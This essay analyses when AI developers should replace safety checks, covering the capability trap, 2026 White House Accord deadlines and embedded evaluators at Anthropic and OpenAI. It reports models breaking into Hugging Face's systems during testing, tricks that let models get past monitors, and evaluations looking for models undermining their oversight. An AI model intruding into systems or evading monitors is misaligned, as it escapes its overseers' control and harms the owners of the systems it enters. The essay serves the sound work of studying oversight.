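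A trial in the first quarter is worthwhile at a 7 per cent chance of success only if the developer notices when the new check fails and goes back to its earlier practice. If it keeps a failed check all year, the total harm is 2.40, and the trial needs a 54 per cent chance of success. A firm rule for stopping therefore makes it reasonable to try many more ideas.

### Running both checks

Running both checks in the first quarter can remove the dip. If the developer acts on whatever either check finds, it misses no more than the 10 per cent that the old check would have missed alone. The year's total is then at most 0.66. If the two checks' misses were unrelated, together they would miss only 1.6 per cent in that quarter, and the total would be about 0.58.

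That limit of 0.66 assumes that the old check keeps its full staff. If the same reviewers split their attention between two sets of alerts, both checks may get worse. Suppose the two together miss 20 per cent. The total is then 0.76, and the developer would have done better to switch outright.

Parallel running is also worth more when the stakes are high. Compared with an outright switch, it saves at least 0.06 in the first quarter and at least 0.48 in the fourth. A developer with only enough experts to do parallel running properly once should reserve them for its most dangerous models.

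### Why firms put improvement off

It may seem odd that firms wait if starting early is so much better. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) examined why most firms get little from improvement methods, such as total quality management and lean production, that bring dramatic results at a few. They concluded that the failures came from how firms introduced a method and from the pressures already acting on the people who had to use it, and had little to do with the particular method.

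One result of these pressures is the capability trap. When managers want more output quickly, staff work harder and spend less time on maintenance, improvement and learning. The firm's capability then declines and its performance falls, so managers push staff even harder.

Sensible people can fall into the trap. Suppose a team has ten evaluators, and each produces 10 units of useful testing a quarter as long as two colleagues keep the test suite up to date. If nobody maintains the suite, everyone's output falls by a tenth each quarter.

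| Quarter | Two maintain the suite, eight test | All ten test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 80 | 81 |
| 4 | 80 | 73 |
| 5 | 80 | 66 |
| 6 | 80 | 59 |

Over the first year, the team that neglects its suite produces 344 units and the careful team produces 320. A manager who sees only annual totals would reward the neglectful team, even though its cumulative output falls behind in the sixth quarter. This pattern is an inverted J-curve, in which the gain comes before the loss.

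Getting out of the trap involves a J-curve. If the neglectful team moves two people back to maintenance in the fourth quarter, its output immediately drops from 73 to 58. The longer it waits, the lower its output will be when it starts to recover, and the harder it will be to ask for maintenance time.

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) studied one firm's attempts to improve two of its main processes. It found that success depended heavily on how managers explained poor performance and how long improvements took to produce results. At an AI developer, a manager who thinks the evaluators are lazy will demand more tests. The evaluators then drop their maintenance work, output rises for a few months, and the manager concludes that they were lazy all along.

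### Does the trap fit AI developers?

Repenning and Sterman developed the theory from manufacturing and petrochemicals. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, extends it to American healthcare and the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge. Some events at AI developers in 2026 also seem to fit the theory. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to company emails, executives wanted faster testing of models, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments is another sign of haste.

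These episodes show pressure to work quickly, but they do not show the whole loop, in which that pressure erodes capability and the erosion increases the pressure.

The second step is doubtful for safety. A factory that neglects its machines soon produces less, so its managers press harder. A developer that neglects its safety tests may release models just as fast, or even faster because the tests find fewer problems to fix. Its managers feel no extra pressure until something goes wrong. An incident can then complete the loop, because the people who respond to it are often the ones who would otherwise be improving the tests. A safety team may therefore fall into the trap more slowly than a factory, and with less warning.

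Competition makes the trap harder to escape, because a developer that takes time to improve its checks can fall behind one that doesn't. But the pauses in 2026, some of which didn't follow an incident, show that leading developers can accept slower research.

Recording the time staff spend running tests separately from the time they spend improving them would also show whether a developer is in the trap. Time spent on improvements would normally drop in the weeks before a release. If it drops before every release and never recovers, the developer is probably using up its safety capability.

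### A sensible order

For a new check that replaces an old one, the arithmetic and the trap together suggest this order:

1. Measure the old check, for instance with planted failures. A developer that doesn't know how much its old check misses can't tell whether the new one is better.
2. Build the complementary practices, such as training reviewers and deciding who may shut a model down. Suppose that without them the new check would settle at missing 8 per cent instead of 4. Adopting it unprepared in the first quarter gives a total of 1.28, so it would be better to spend that quarter preparing and adopt in the second, for 0.90.
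3. Try the new check on low-risk models. If a small model accounts for 1 of the 8 units of stakes in the fourth quarter, trying the check on that model alone risks 0.06 units of harm instead of 0.48.
4. Keep the old check in force until the new one meets a stated bar.
5. Hold back releases of the most dangerous models during the change. If this halves the stakes in the fourth quarter, switching then gives 1.34, which is better than never switching.

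Preparation can go on too long. Removing the dip, so that the new check misses 10 per cent in its first quarter instead of 16, does not by itself justify a quarter's delay. The total would be 0.78, compared with 0.72 for adopting at once. Delay is justified when preparation makes the check permanently better, but usually not for minor refinements.

A monitor that does well on a low-risk model may still fail on a more capable one, because the weaker model may never attempt the kind of escape the monitor needs to catch. Before relying on the monitor, the developer should also run it on recordings of its most capable models.

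In the fourth step, a poor check can pass by luck. Suppose the developer plants 100 failures and switches to the new check only if it misses five or fewer. A check that misses 10 per cent of failures on average, and so is no better than the old one, would pass about 6 per cent of the time. One that misses 4 per cent on average would pass about 79 per cent of the time, so the developer would sometimes have to repeat the test on a good check.

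### When to depart from it

Delaying a release costs money and can also reduce safety. If the new model behaves better than the current one, a delay leaves people using the worse model for longer. Some users may also switch to a competitor with weaker checks. The case for waiting is strongest when the new model brings a new danger, such as much greater hacking ability, and weak when it is a safer version of a model already on sale.

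Holding back a release also doesn't protect anyone from a model that the developer is already using internally. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were being tested at the time.

Parallel running takes up experts' time, but a developer can limit it to the tasks that could do the most harm. Suppose a fifth of an agent's tasks account for four fifths of the potential harm. If both checks cover only those tasks in the fourth quarter, the dip adds at most about 0.10 units of harm instead of 0.48, with roughly a fifth of the extra work that covering every task would take.

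An urgent hazard can justify a sudden switch. If a newly discovered trick lets models get past the old check 40 per cent of the time, a new check that misses 16 per cent is better from its first day. When the old practice is dangerous, as OpenAI's hacking tests were in July, the developer should stop it first. Stopping also gives the developer time to prepare the replacement.

### Deadlines for auditors

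Governments can also set the timetable. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. President Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing them.

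The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
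| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board check its compliance | January 2027 |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

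There is a good case for such deadlines. While stakes are rising, each quarter of delay does more harm than the last. A shared date also weakens the capability trap, because managers can no longer postpone the work in favour of the next release, and no signatory falls behind the other five by going first.

The risk of a dip also looks small, since an outside auditor adds a check without having to replace one. The danger is in how companies meet the deadline. A company that moved its best evaluators to a new team in December would weaken its existing tests, and its experts would have to brief an auditor in the same month. Six companies are also looking for auditors at once, and few organisations can do the job.

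The order of the deadlines is questionable too. The companies must hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards, so an auditor who starts in December may have little to audit against. This would matter less if the auditor used January to criticise the draft standards. But a company could also write standards that it already meets and then ask the auditor to confirm this.

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and so adopt the practice without learning anything from it. A second deadline, for results, would help. For example, each auditor could have until the end of March to plant failures in the company's monitoring and report what share the company's staff caught.

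None of the five commitments slows releases while the companies make these changes. A company that is weaker during the changeover could still release its most capable model then.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories had already given outsiders access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and they depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

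Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, before its access widened. Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

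The arrangement produced a useful result just three weeks after the announcement, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern it caused among researchers, some of whom called for new regulation.

But outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say which of them relied on redacted evidence.

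In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. The ban on vetoes, announced a month later, partly answers the last point, because METR can now embarrass Anthropic in public. But METR still can't stop a training run, and Anthropic doesn't have to act on its findings.

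OpenAI began more cautiously. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Critics told NPR that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

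Embedded evaluations vary in length and purpose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. The non-profit's staff can read models' raw reasoning, including that of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally.

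The advice to start where the stakes are low is a weak reason for OpenAI to begin embedded evaluation with a pilot. A developer limits the trial of a replacement check because a bad replacement lets more failures through. Embedded evaluators don't replace any check, so giving them wide access should not make OpenAI's existing checks worse, provided its staff have time to help them. Every extra person with access could leak information, which is a reason to screen evaluators carefully and have them work on site, as OpenAI is doing with Transluce, but it doesn't explain why they should see so little once they are there.

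Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though these may be its most capable and least tested. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will see the unpublished results.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and its choice of partners but hoped it would lead to the access Altman had promised. The Accord's first deadline will come before the early projects can show whether this will happen. Transluce's project runs into January, and Apollo Research's will last until at least mid-March. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not agreed on the details. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it refused, so outsiders can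 see whether the access is widening.
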